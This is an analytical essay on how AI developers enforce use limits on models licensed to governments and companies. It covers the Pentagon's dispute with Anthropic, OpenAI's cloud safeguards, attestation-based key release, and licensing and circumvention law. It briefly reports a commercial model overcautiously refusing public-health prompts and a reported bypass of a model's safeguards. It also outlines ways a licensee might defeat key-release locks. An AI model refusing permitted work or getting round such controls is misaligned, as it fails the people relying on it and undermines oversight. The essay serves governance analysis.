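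Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks. If so, Google operates the safeguard, but the customer has a large say in how strict it is. In the telecoms example, this would be like letting the company set the threshold at which the safety classifier blocks a prompt. None of the Google papers released so far contains a section on system oversight, but this is weak evidence that Google's agreement lacks one, because the papers for its classified work have not been released.

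### What the supplier can see

In April 2026 Anthropic repeated to the appeals court in Washington that it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

An Anthropic executive asked a military software contractor what role Claude had played in an American operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Even so, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, cited the question as a reason to treat the company as a security risk. If a licensor has no agreed audit right, a customer may take even a simple enquiry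 as a threat.

OpenAI says its cloud design lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the company's limits. Its classifiers can examine prompts and answers as they pass through the service. However, it is unclear from the published extracts whether OpenAI's staff may read a flagged conversation, or whether a cleared engineer who sees a breach may report it to colleagues without clearance. If neither is allowed, the classifiers might detect a breach without anyone who can end the contract learning of it.

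The 2025 agreements allowed the Pentagon to brief all four companies on its missions. These briefings could help a developer understand what the military wants from a model, but they do not replace records of how the military uses it.

### Power to stop use

Anthropic cannot shut down a model it has delivered, so its main power is to refuse to supply the next version while the old one gradually becomes less useful. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude to identify targets in Iran in March, after the Pentagon had announced its break with the company. Hegseth's order allowed up to six months for the changeover, so this use did not necessarily violate it. But it shows that the military could keep using the model after relations with its supplier had collapsed.

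OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". Because it runs the safeguards, it can presumably also block particular requests without ending the agreement, much as Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions. The extracts contain no notice period or terms on whether OpenAI may suspend the service during a dispute over a suspected breach.

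Google reportedly has no veto, but it might still be able to end its contract. However, if the contract allows every lawful use, Google would have to show that a use was illegal before calling it a breach.

### What happened

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. OpenAI signed its agreement that day.

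The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, which led to two court cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the first law covers adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, not companies that openly insist on contract terms.

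Lin noted that the government had changed its reasons. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal.

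The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the second designation during what it called "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI models and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough reason to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

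Those two judges formed the majority that upheld the designation on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person's motive doesn't matter. Anthropic had argued that it has no kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the Pentagon's motive, finding that it had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI.

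Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" requires deception and that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any supplier replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had overturned three major rulings that favoured the government. The second designation remains in force for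 now, although Lin has struck down the first.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The customer was therefore the party that could impose heavy losses in this dispute. The two sides disagreed about whether the limits should stay in the contract; Anthropic had not accused the Pentagon of breaking them.

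### Are OpenAI's limits "more enforceable"?

OpenAI argues that its limits are "more enforceable" than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's, because it keeps the model in the cloud, runs the safeguards and has security-cleared staff involved. The comparison with Anthropic is partly right, because a supplier that can screen requests and change its classifiers is better able to enforce its limits than one with only a contract.

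This helps most with the limit on autonomous weapons, because a drone that loses its connection can't use a model in a distant data centre. OpenAI's claim that its design makes fully autonomous weapons impossible seems too strong. As long as the connection held, a model in the cloud could choose targets and send them to another program that launches the attack.

The design is less effective at enforcing limits on surveillance. Suppose an analyst uploads 200,000 phone locations bought from a data broker and asks which phones visited a particular mosque. A classifier can flag this as tracking, but may not be able to determine whether the phones' owners are American or whether the analyst is looking for one foreign suspect. It also cannot detect whether an official reviewed the model's answer before making a high-stakes decision.

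OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where existing rules require human control, while Anthropic's ban applied regardless of those rules. The Intercept concludes that OpenAI's deal permits anything the government considers legal. OpenAI may therefore have better means of enforcing a weaker limit. Amodei was harsher in a leaked memo to his staff, reportedly calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", but OpenAI was a rival that had just won the work his company was losing.

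The Intercept (2026) objected in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of its contract, so outsiders had to take its claims on trust. The later release of more than 400 pages on all four companies' agreements, many heavily redacted, did not change this. OpenAI made its claim the day after signing, when it could describe a design but not results. Neither its extracts nor the released papers show how often its classifiers have blocked a military request, or whether anyone has investigated a suspected breach. A lack of reported breaches would prove little, since the evidence would probably be classified. Three agreements with one customer also can't show which approach works best, particularly when Google's terms for classified work are mostly unknown.

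### The objection to a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's main objection was that Anthropic's terms would give a private company "an operational veto" over the armed forces, as Michael put it in the memo behind the designation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

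The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more broadly that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

This argument is strong against a requirement to phone for permission, because a commander with ten minutes to respond to an attack can't wait for an unelected executive. The argument is weaker against a ban written into the contract, because the Pentagon knows about the ban before it signs, can plan around it and can buy another model for the excluded work. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from.

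A badly designed safeguard can still interrupt legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. A similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that the Pentagon could avoid uncertainty about such refusals by making "a clean break" with Anthropic, instead of examining every possible use of Claude.

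If a contract allows all lawful uses, the government usually decides for itself what is lawful, often in secret, and Amodei's example of purchased data shows how much the law may permit. But some critics of the military's use of AI are also uneasy about letting companies set the limits. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that decisions about targeting and guardrails in war are "ultimately state obligations".

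### Where attestation would fit

None of the three agreements is publicly known to use attestation-based key release, so they are only indirect evidence about how well it would work. OpenAI's account mentions neither attestation nor keys. Lin describes Anthropic's role as ending when it hands over the model, which would rule out a key lease that Anthropic controls.

A key lease would have let Anthropic stop Claude by refusing to renew the lease, but it would also have weakened Anthropic's defence in court, which relied heavily on the company being unable to interfere with a model after delivery. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, a company that can switch off a military system by withholding a key is much more likely to count as someone who may "deny" its function. The Pentagon's objection to a veto would have been considerably stronger unless the contract tightly restricted when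 Anthropic could refuse renewal.

Attestation without a lease could have served the Pentagon instead. The government told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a new version of Claude before delivering it. If the Pentagon recorded a measurement of each version it tested, and its servers accepted only versions that matched, nobody could swap the weights between testing and deployment. But a version with hidden behaviour that the tests had missed would still pass the check.

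## A licence that uses both, and who may refuse a key

The telecoms licence has to describe the approved software both in words that a court can apply and in measurements that a key service can compare. If the two descriptions don't match, the company could lose its key while obeying the contract, or keep the key while breaching the contract.

### Clauses that tie the contract to the key

The approved measurements belong in a schedule, a list attached to the licence that the parties can change without renegotiating the rest. The telecoms company's schedule would contain the measurements of builds 7 and 8, the classifier settings, the permitted firmware, the identities of the 64 CPUs and the length of the key lease. Each measurement needs a plain description beside it, because a judge can't tell from a hash which program it identifies.

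The schedule should also include a hash of the release policy. In NVIDIA's design the model provider defines this policy and a separate authority applies it, so the two could end up with different versions. If the key service reports the hash of the policy it is using, either party can spot a mismatch.

An ordinary update could take four steps:

1. The licensor sends the company a new build, its measurement and a list of changes.
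2. The company tests the build on one server for up to 30 days. It may object if the build is insecure, exposes customers' data or runs much more slowly.
3. Both parties sign a new line in the schedule, and the key authority adds the measurement to its list.
4. The old build keeps working for another 60 days.

Firmware comes from the chip maker, so the licensor needs a deadline for approving it, perhaps five working days. The licence must also specify what happens if the licensor doesn't reply. Counting silence as approval could allow flawed firmware, while counting it as refusal could leave the company with a deadline to install a patch that the key service rejects. One compromise is to keep the old version valid and pause the patching deadline until the licensor answers.

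An update can also add a use restriction without any amendment to the contract. For example, build 9's classifier might block all questions about immigration when the company's largest customer is an immigration ministry. The licence should forbid updates that block uses the acceptable-use policy allows, and let the company stay on the old build while an expert decides any dispute.

A routine repair can make an attestation fail, so a failure shouldn't automatically count as a breach. A clause might read:

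> If a server fails attestation, the Licensor may withhold the key from that server. The Partner must explain the failure within five working days. If it does not, the Licensor may inspect the server, and the Partner is in breach of rule 1 unless it shows that the server ran no unapproved software.

The last sentence puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the server and its maintenance records. If the licensor's mistake caused the failure, the company should get a refund of about $274 a day for each server, based on a fee of $100,000 per server per year. The licensor should also word rules 1 and 2 as conditions, as Jacobsen's licence did with "provided that", so that it can still claim infringement if copyright covers the build.

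Attestation records can spare both sides an argument about what a server was running on a particular date. The licence can require a court or arbitrator to presume that the records are accurate unless someone shows otherwise. The key authority must then store the signed evidence, the nonce, the chip makers' certificates and the list of measurements approved on that date, because nobody can recheck a result recorded only as "pass" four years later. Under NVIDIA's division of roles, the model provider is not trusted with the customer's operational logs, so the licence should expressly give the licensor a copy of the attestation log. American federal courts accept a qualified person's certificate that an electronic process produces accurate records, usually without live testimony. The certificate shows that the record is genuine, but the parties can still dispute what the record proves.

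These records are only as reliable as the company's physical custody of the servers. If the company finds a broken seal or is late in reporting a suspected leak, the presumption should lapse for the affected server until the licensor has inspected it.

In return for attestation, the company can ask for narrower audits. An auditor needn't check the software version on each of the 64 servers and can instead examine the gateway, customer records, samples of prompts and any models the company has trained. The licence should restore the full audit right if researchers publish an attack that works on the company's processors, since the attestation records would then be much weaker evidence.

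Such an attack could also leak the weights even if neither party is at fault. A fair split would have the licensor bear losses from flaws that nobody knew about or that its own build contained, and the company bear losses from broken custody or late patches. If the company had 14 days to patch a flaw, the licensor would bear the loss from a leak on day 10, and the company would bear the loss from a leak on day 20. Neither should count on recovering much from the chip maker, whose terms probably limit its liability.

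When the licence ends, the key authority stops renewing leases. The licence should say whether this happens at once or after a wind-down period in which the company can move its customers to another model. The company must still be able to read its own logs, so the build should encrypt them with a different key from the one that protects the weights.

### Dividing the five rules

| Rule | Enforced by | Reason |
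|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved build | Both | The key service can check the build and its settings. The contract covers tampering at the gateway, late patches and attacks on the hardware. |
| 2. 64 named servers | Both | The key service can refuse a 65th server. The contract covers physical custody and leaked copies, and can allow an emergency replacement. |
| 3. No barred customers | Mainly contract | The build can demand a customer credential, but people have to find out who owns the customer and who else uses its account. |
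| 4. No mass surveillance | Contract | The purpose lies outside the machine. Refusing a key can punish a breach that someone has found by other means. |
| 5. No competing model | Contract | The build can slow the collection of outputs but can't control what happens to them afterwards. |

In practice, a licensor that controls the key can enforce all five rules, including those listed under "contract", by refusing to renew the key. It can do this even when it is wrong about the facts.

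### Hold-up

Economists call it "hold-up" when one company presses a business partner for better terms after the partner has become dependent on it. Before signing, the telecoms company can choose among several developers, and competition limits what each can charge. Suppose that after installation, switching to another model would cost the company $12 million in new software, testing and penalties owed to ministries. It would then be better off paying its developer any extra sum below $12 million than switching.

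A licensor that doesn't control the keys can exploit this too, but its threats take effect more slowly. If it wrongly ends the contract, the model keeps running while the parties argue. With a 24-hour key lease, the model stops within a day, and the company may have to pay before any court has heard the case. The licensor may not need to break the contract openly, because it could delay approving firmware or raise an old failed attestation just before a price negotiation.

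A company that expects this will protect itself before signing. It might demand a lower price, build fewer products around the model or keep a second model ready. A second model that costs $2 million a year may be worth buying if it cuts the cost of switching from $12 million to $3 million. But a more trustworthy arrangement would avoid that cost, so the licensor has some interest in limiting its own power.

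Withholding a key until the buyer pays predates AI. *The Danger With Time Bombs* (Grosdidier, 2011) describes software that stops working after a set date unless the buyer pays a licence or maintenance fee for a key that resets the clock.

### Mistaken refusal

A licensor acting in good faith can also refuse a key by mistake. A typing error in the list of approved measurements could stop all 64 servers as their leases ran out. Mistaken refusals based on suspicion are harder to avoid, because a licensor that waits for certainty lets a real breach continue.

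Let *q* be the probability that the company is in breach, *h* the harm from letting a real breach continue for a day, and *c* the harm from wrongly stopping the model for a day. Refusing at once does less expected harm than waiting if

*qh* > (1 − *q*)*c*, or equivalently *q* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

With invented figures of $200,000 for *h* and $500,000 for *c*, the licensor should be more than 71% sure before it refuses the model key, which would cut off every customer, including the hospital. If each customer has its own credential, the licensor can cut off only the suspected ministry. That might reduce *c* to $20,000, so the licensor could act sooner, when it is only 9% sure.

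The formula assumes that the licensor gives everyone's losses equal weight. A licensor that bears none of the loss from a mistaken refusal will refuse too readily, while one that is liable for all of it may wait too long, especially if the victims of the breach have no claim against it.

### Government compulsion

The US government can suddenly force a developer to withdraw a model, as it did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To ensure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

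The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026) reprinted the fuller text, in which the company described the evidence it had received as verbal and the technique as narrow, and disagreed that this justified withdrawing the model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

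Anthropic could comply quickly because it controlled access. If the telecoms company were outside the United States and its American licensor received a similar order, a 24-hour lease would let the licensor stop the last server by the following evening. The licensor could therefore hardly tell the government that compliance was impossible, as it might have done after a one-time key release. An 18-day interruption would affect about 490,000 sessions, even though neither the company nor its customers had broken any rule.

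A licence can require the licensor to pass on such an order within hours, apply it as narrowly as the law allows, refund fees and challenge the order in court. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe. They see these promises as an implicit admission that the services remain exposed to American jurisdiction. A court challenge may also take longer than the interruption.

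Microsoft also lets some customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke its access to their data. This is much like the licensor's power to refuse a key, but it doesn't guarantee that the service will continue. A telecoms company that held its own data key could stop a foreign supplier from reading its records, but it could still lose access to the supplier's model.

### The law on switching off a customer's software

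Electronic self-help is the legal term for a licensor disabling a customer's software without first going to court. In October 1990, after the cosmetics company Revlon had stopped paying for inventory software from a small supplier, Logisticon, the supplier dialled into Revlon's computers in the middle of the night and disabled the software. The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990) reported Revlon's claim that this shut two distribution centres for three days. According to Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick*, the disputed bill was $180,000, and Revlon claimed that the warehouses had been unable to ship up to $60 million of goods.

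The stoppage therefore held up goods worth over 300 times the bill, although Revlon presumably shipped most of them later. Logisticon defended itself by saying that it was a small company with no remedies left. That is the best argument for self-help, since a small licensor may run out of money before it wins a lawsuit against a large customer. Revlon sued, but the parties settled, so no court decided who was right.

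Courts have reached different results in other cases, depending largely on what the customer had agreed to. In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement*, a federal appeals court in 1992 upheld a ruling for a supplier that had remotely deactivated software after customers stopped paying, as the licence allowed. That year, in *Werner, Zaroff v. Lewis*, a New York court awarded punitive damages against a programmer who had hidden an instruction in a law firm's billing software that stopped it at a certain claim number.

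Computer-crime law may apply as well. Lawrence and Choe (2020), in *Avoiding Claims Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, discuss *Parziale v. HP*, a dispute over a firmware update that HP sent remotely to customers' printers. They think the ruling shows how broadly federal computer-fraud law could apply. A licensor that declines to renew a key is probably safer than HP or Logisticon, because the server contacts the licensor and not the other way round. The approved build erases the weights on the company's machine, but the company has agreed to run that build.

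The most detailed rules are in the *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*, usually shortened to UCITA, a model law for American states. It is lenient towards online services. If a customer seriously breaks a contract for access to someone else's computer system, the provider can cut off access without a waiting period (section 814). It is much stricter about disabling a copy that the customer holds. Virginia's version of section 816, in the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help*, forbids self-help entirely in mass-market transactions. In other deals, a licensor that cancels for breach has to meet these requirements:

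- The customer must have agreed to self-help separately, since signing the licence as a whole is not enough.
- The licensor must notify a named person of the alleged breach and then wait 45 days. The model law required only 15.
- The licensor may not proceed if it has reason to know that this will cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest that substantially affects outsiders.

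A court can also block self-help that the licence allows. If the licensor breaks these rules, the customer can recover direct losses. In some cases, such as when the licensor gave no notice, the customer can also recover consequential losses, even if the licence excludes them. The parties can't waive the protections before a breach, though they may strengthen them.

During a 45-day wait, the telecoms company would handle about 1.2 million sessions. Whether the licensor has to wait depends on a companion provision, the Code of Virginia's *Electronic regulation of performance*, which covers software locks that prevent uses contrary to the contract. Three refusals by the telecoms licensor show how it might apply:

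| Why the server gets no key | Likely treatment in Virginia |
|---|---|
| The licence reached its end date | Lawful, because a lock may prevent use after a stated period |
| The server loaded unapproved software | Probably lawful, because a lock may prevent a use inconsistent with the agreement |
| The licensor cancelled over suspected surveillance | Disputed, and possibly subject to the 45-day wait |

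The third case is difficult because the provision doesn't authorise a lock as a remedy for breach, and "affirmative acts" of self-help remain subject to section 816. But refusing to prevent an authorised lock from operating doesn't count as such an act. The licensor could argue that the lease expired by itself and that it only declined to prevent this. The company could reply that a 24-hour lease inside a three-year licence is not a real expiry date, and that someone at the licensor chose to remove the company's servers from the approved list. A court could reasonably accept either argument, so a cautious licensor would obtain separate consent and give notice.

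The provision also doesn't authorise a lock that keeps customers from their own information. This is a legal reason to use a separate key for the logs.

Only Maryland and Virginia adopted UCITA, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Adopts Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*. Wiggin and Dana's *E-commerce* (2003) reports that Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia passed laws to override it. LawJournalNewsletters' *Develoments of Note* (2003) reports that UCITA's sponsor withdrew support in July 2003, citing a lack of acceptance and widespread political opposition. Outside Maryland and Virginia, a licensor in the United States depends mostly on its contract and on older case law. Section 816 of UCITA is still a useful drafting checklist.

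The European Union has no close equivalent for business licences, but several of its rules are relevant. Its directive on attacks against information systems makes it a crime to intentionally and seriously interrupt a computer system "without right", so the licensor needs clear permission in the contract to refuse a key. Since January 2025, banks and other financial firms have had to include termination notice periods in their contracts for computing services, and a transition period if the service supports a critical function. A telecoms company that sells to banks would need matching terms from its licensor. The EU's Data Act treats some one-sided terms as unfair, including rights to terminate at unreasonably short notice, but it is unclear whether the Act covers licences for model weights. French and German competition law can limit hold-up by restraining a firm that abuses a partner's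 economic dependence, even if the firm doesn't dominate its market.

### Limits on refusing a key

Any safeguard that makes a wrongful refusal harder also makes a justified one slower or less certain. The session counts below assume the telecoms company's usual traffic.

| Safeguard | How it helps the partner | What it costs in enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and a grace period | Time to explain, fix the problem or change supplier | A 14-day period allows about 380,000 more sessions, and time to hide evidence |
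| Independent key authority | The licensor can't refuse a key to win better terms | Slower decisions, and another organisation that might make mistakes or favour the partner |
| Release by two of three parties | The licensor can't stop the model alone | The partner and one other party can keep the model running against the licensor's wishes |
| Emergency continuity key | Essential services survive an outage or a wrongful refusal | A partner in breach can use it too |
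| Fast arbitration | A neutral person reviews the refusal before losses grow | If the model runs during a 15-day procedure, about 410,000 more sessions |

An independent key authority would apply the agreed policy under a contract with both parties. Each party should pay half its fees, and neither should be able to dismiss it alone. By default, NVIDIA doesn't trust the key-release authority to administer the server, which keeps the organisation that runs a machine from also judging it. The authority can check a measurement as well as the licensor can. It is less able to judge an allegation of surveillance, so the licence should specify what it should accept as sufficient, such as an arbitrator's order. The authority would also be subject to its own government. American officials might find it harder to compel an authority outside the United States, but export rules could still apply to an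 American model.

Splitting the key avoids depending completely on one authority. Secret sharing can divide a key into three shares so that any two reconstruct it and one alone reveals nothing. The licensor, the company and an independent body could each hold one. After the server passed attestation, they would send their shares directly into its protected memory, so the company would never see the whole key.

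The arrangement also makes outages rarer. If each party's service works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, at least two of the three are unavailable for about a minute and a half a year. A single service would be down for nearly nine hours, and a system that needed all three shares would be down for about 26. The weakness is that a company could collude with the independent body to renew its keys even if the licensor objected.

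A continuity key should be hard to abuse. The licence could limit it to 14 days a year and to named customers such as hospitals and emergency services, and require each use to be reported automatically to both sides. The key should still work only on the approved build, so that rules 1 and 2 still apply in an emergency.

Arbitration is useful only if it is quick. The International Chamber of Commerce's rules normally give an emergency arbitrator 15 days to make an order. The parties have to decide whether the model keeps running during the case. The company has a reason to delay the case if the model keeps running, and the licensor has a reason to delay it if the model is shut off.

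Whether the licensor may refuse a key on its own authority can depend on its reason. An altered build or a suspected leak of the weights justifies an immediate stop, because the harm may be permanent and a fresh attestation can clear up many innocent failures. If the licensor suspects one ministry of surveillance, it should be able to suspend that ministry's credential at once, but should need an arbitrator's order to stop the other customers. A dispute about fees never justifies withholding a key before a ruling, because money can repair the licensor's loss. This would prevent most hold-up and reserve the quickest refusals for rules that a machine can check. It would also partly reassure customers that fear a supplier's veto over their operations, as the Pentagon did.

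### Laws against breaking the lock

A partner might also try to get around the key service. The contract should expressly forbid this, but it wouldn't bind an outsider who sells the partner a tool for doing so. American copyright law can apply to both the partner and the outsider. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and restricts trade in circumvention tools.

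Section 1201 protects only locks on works "protected by copyright", so if Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright doesn't cover weights, a licensor can't use it to protect a lock that holds only weights. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), where a printer maker had used a chip to keep rival toner cartridges out of its printers. The court found that copyright probably did not protect the small program on the cartridge, so the law did not protect access to it. Copyright did cover a larger program inside the printer, but the chip did not control access to that program, since anyone who bought the printer could read it from memory.

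The licensor could try to solve this by encrypting the weights together with software that copyright does cover, such as the program that runs the model. But if the company reviewed that program's source code before agreeing to run it, the encryption no longer controls access to the program, much as in *Lexmark*. An encrypted safety classifier might be a better basis for a claim, provided that its code is encrypted as well as its weights.

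Courts also disagree about whether breaking the lock must be connected to copyright infringement to be unlawful. In the World of Warcraft case, the Ninth Circuit required no such connection and found the bot seller liable for evading Blizzard's detection software, even though using bots did not infringe copyright. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute about garage-door openers, the Federal Circuit required a reasonable relationship to infringement. The Ninth Circuit's view suits a model licensor better, because a partner that misuses the model may not be infringing copyright.

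It may also be unclear what counts as circumventing the lock. Extracting the weights from protected memory probably does. If the company instead forged an attestation with a stolen signing key, the key service would release the model key as normal. Some American trial courts have held that using a genuine password without permission isn't circumvention, and the company could argue the same about a genuine signing key. The licensor could reply that the attestation was still forged, and that using it to obtain the model key circumvented the lock. A company that runs the approved build on an approved server but uses it for surveillance hasn't circumvented the lock, so section 1201 doesn't help enforce rule 4.

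A licensor that wins its case can choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving its loss. If a court counted one act for each of the 64 servers, the maximum would be $160,000, far less than the $20 million the company might earn from a serious breach. An injunction against the seller of a circumvention tool could be worth more to the licensor than these damages.

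EU law has a similar gap. It protects locks on material covered by copyright, related rights or the special EU right in databases. A licensor would struggle to argue that its weights are a database, because the definition requires independent items that a user can access individually, and a single weight has no meaning by itself.

Section 1201 also exempts lawfully authorised investigative, security and intelligence work by US federal, state and local governments and their contractors. So if the telecoms company's customer were a US intelligence agency and it broke the lock, the licensor might have no claim under this law, even if copyright covered the weights.
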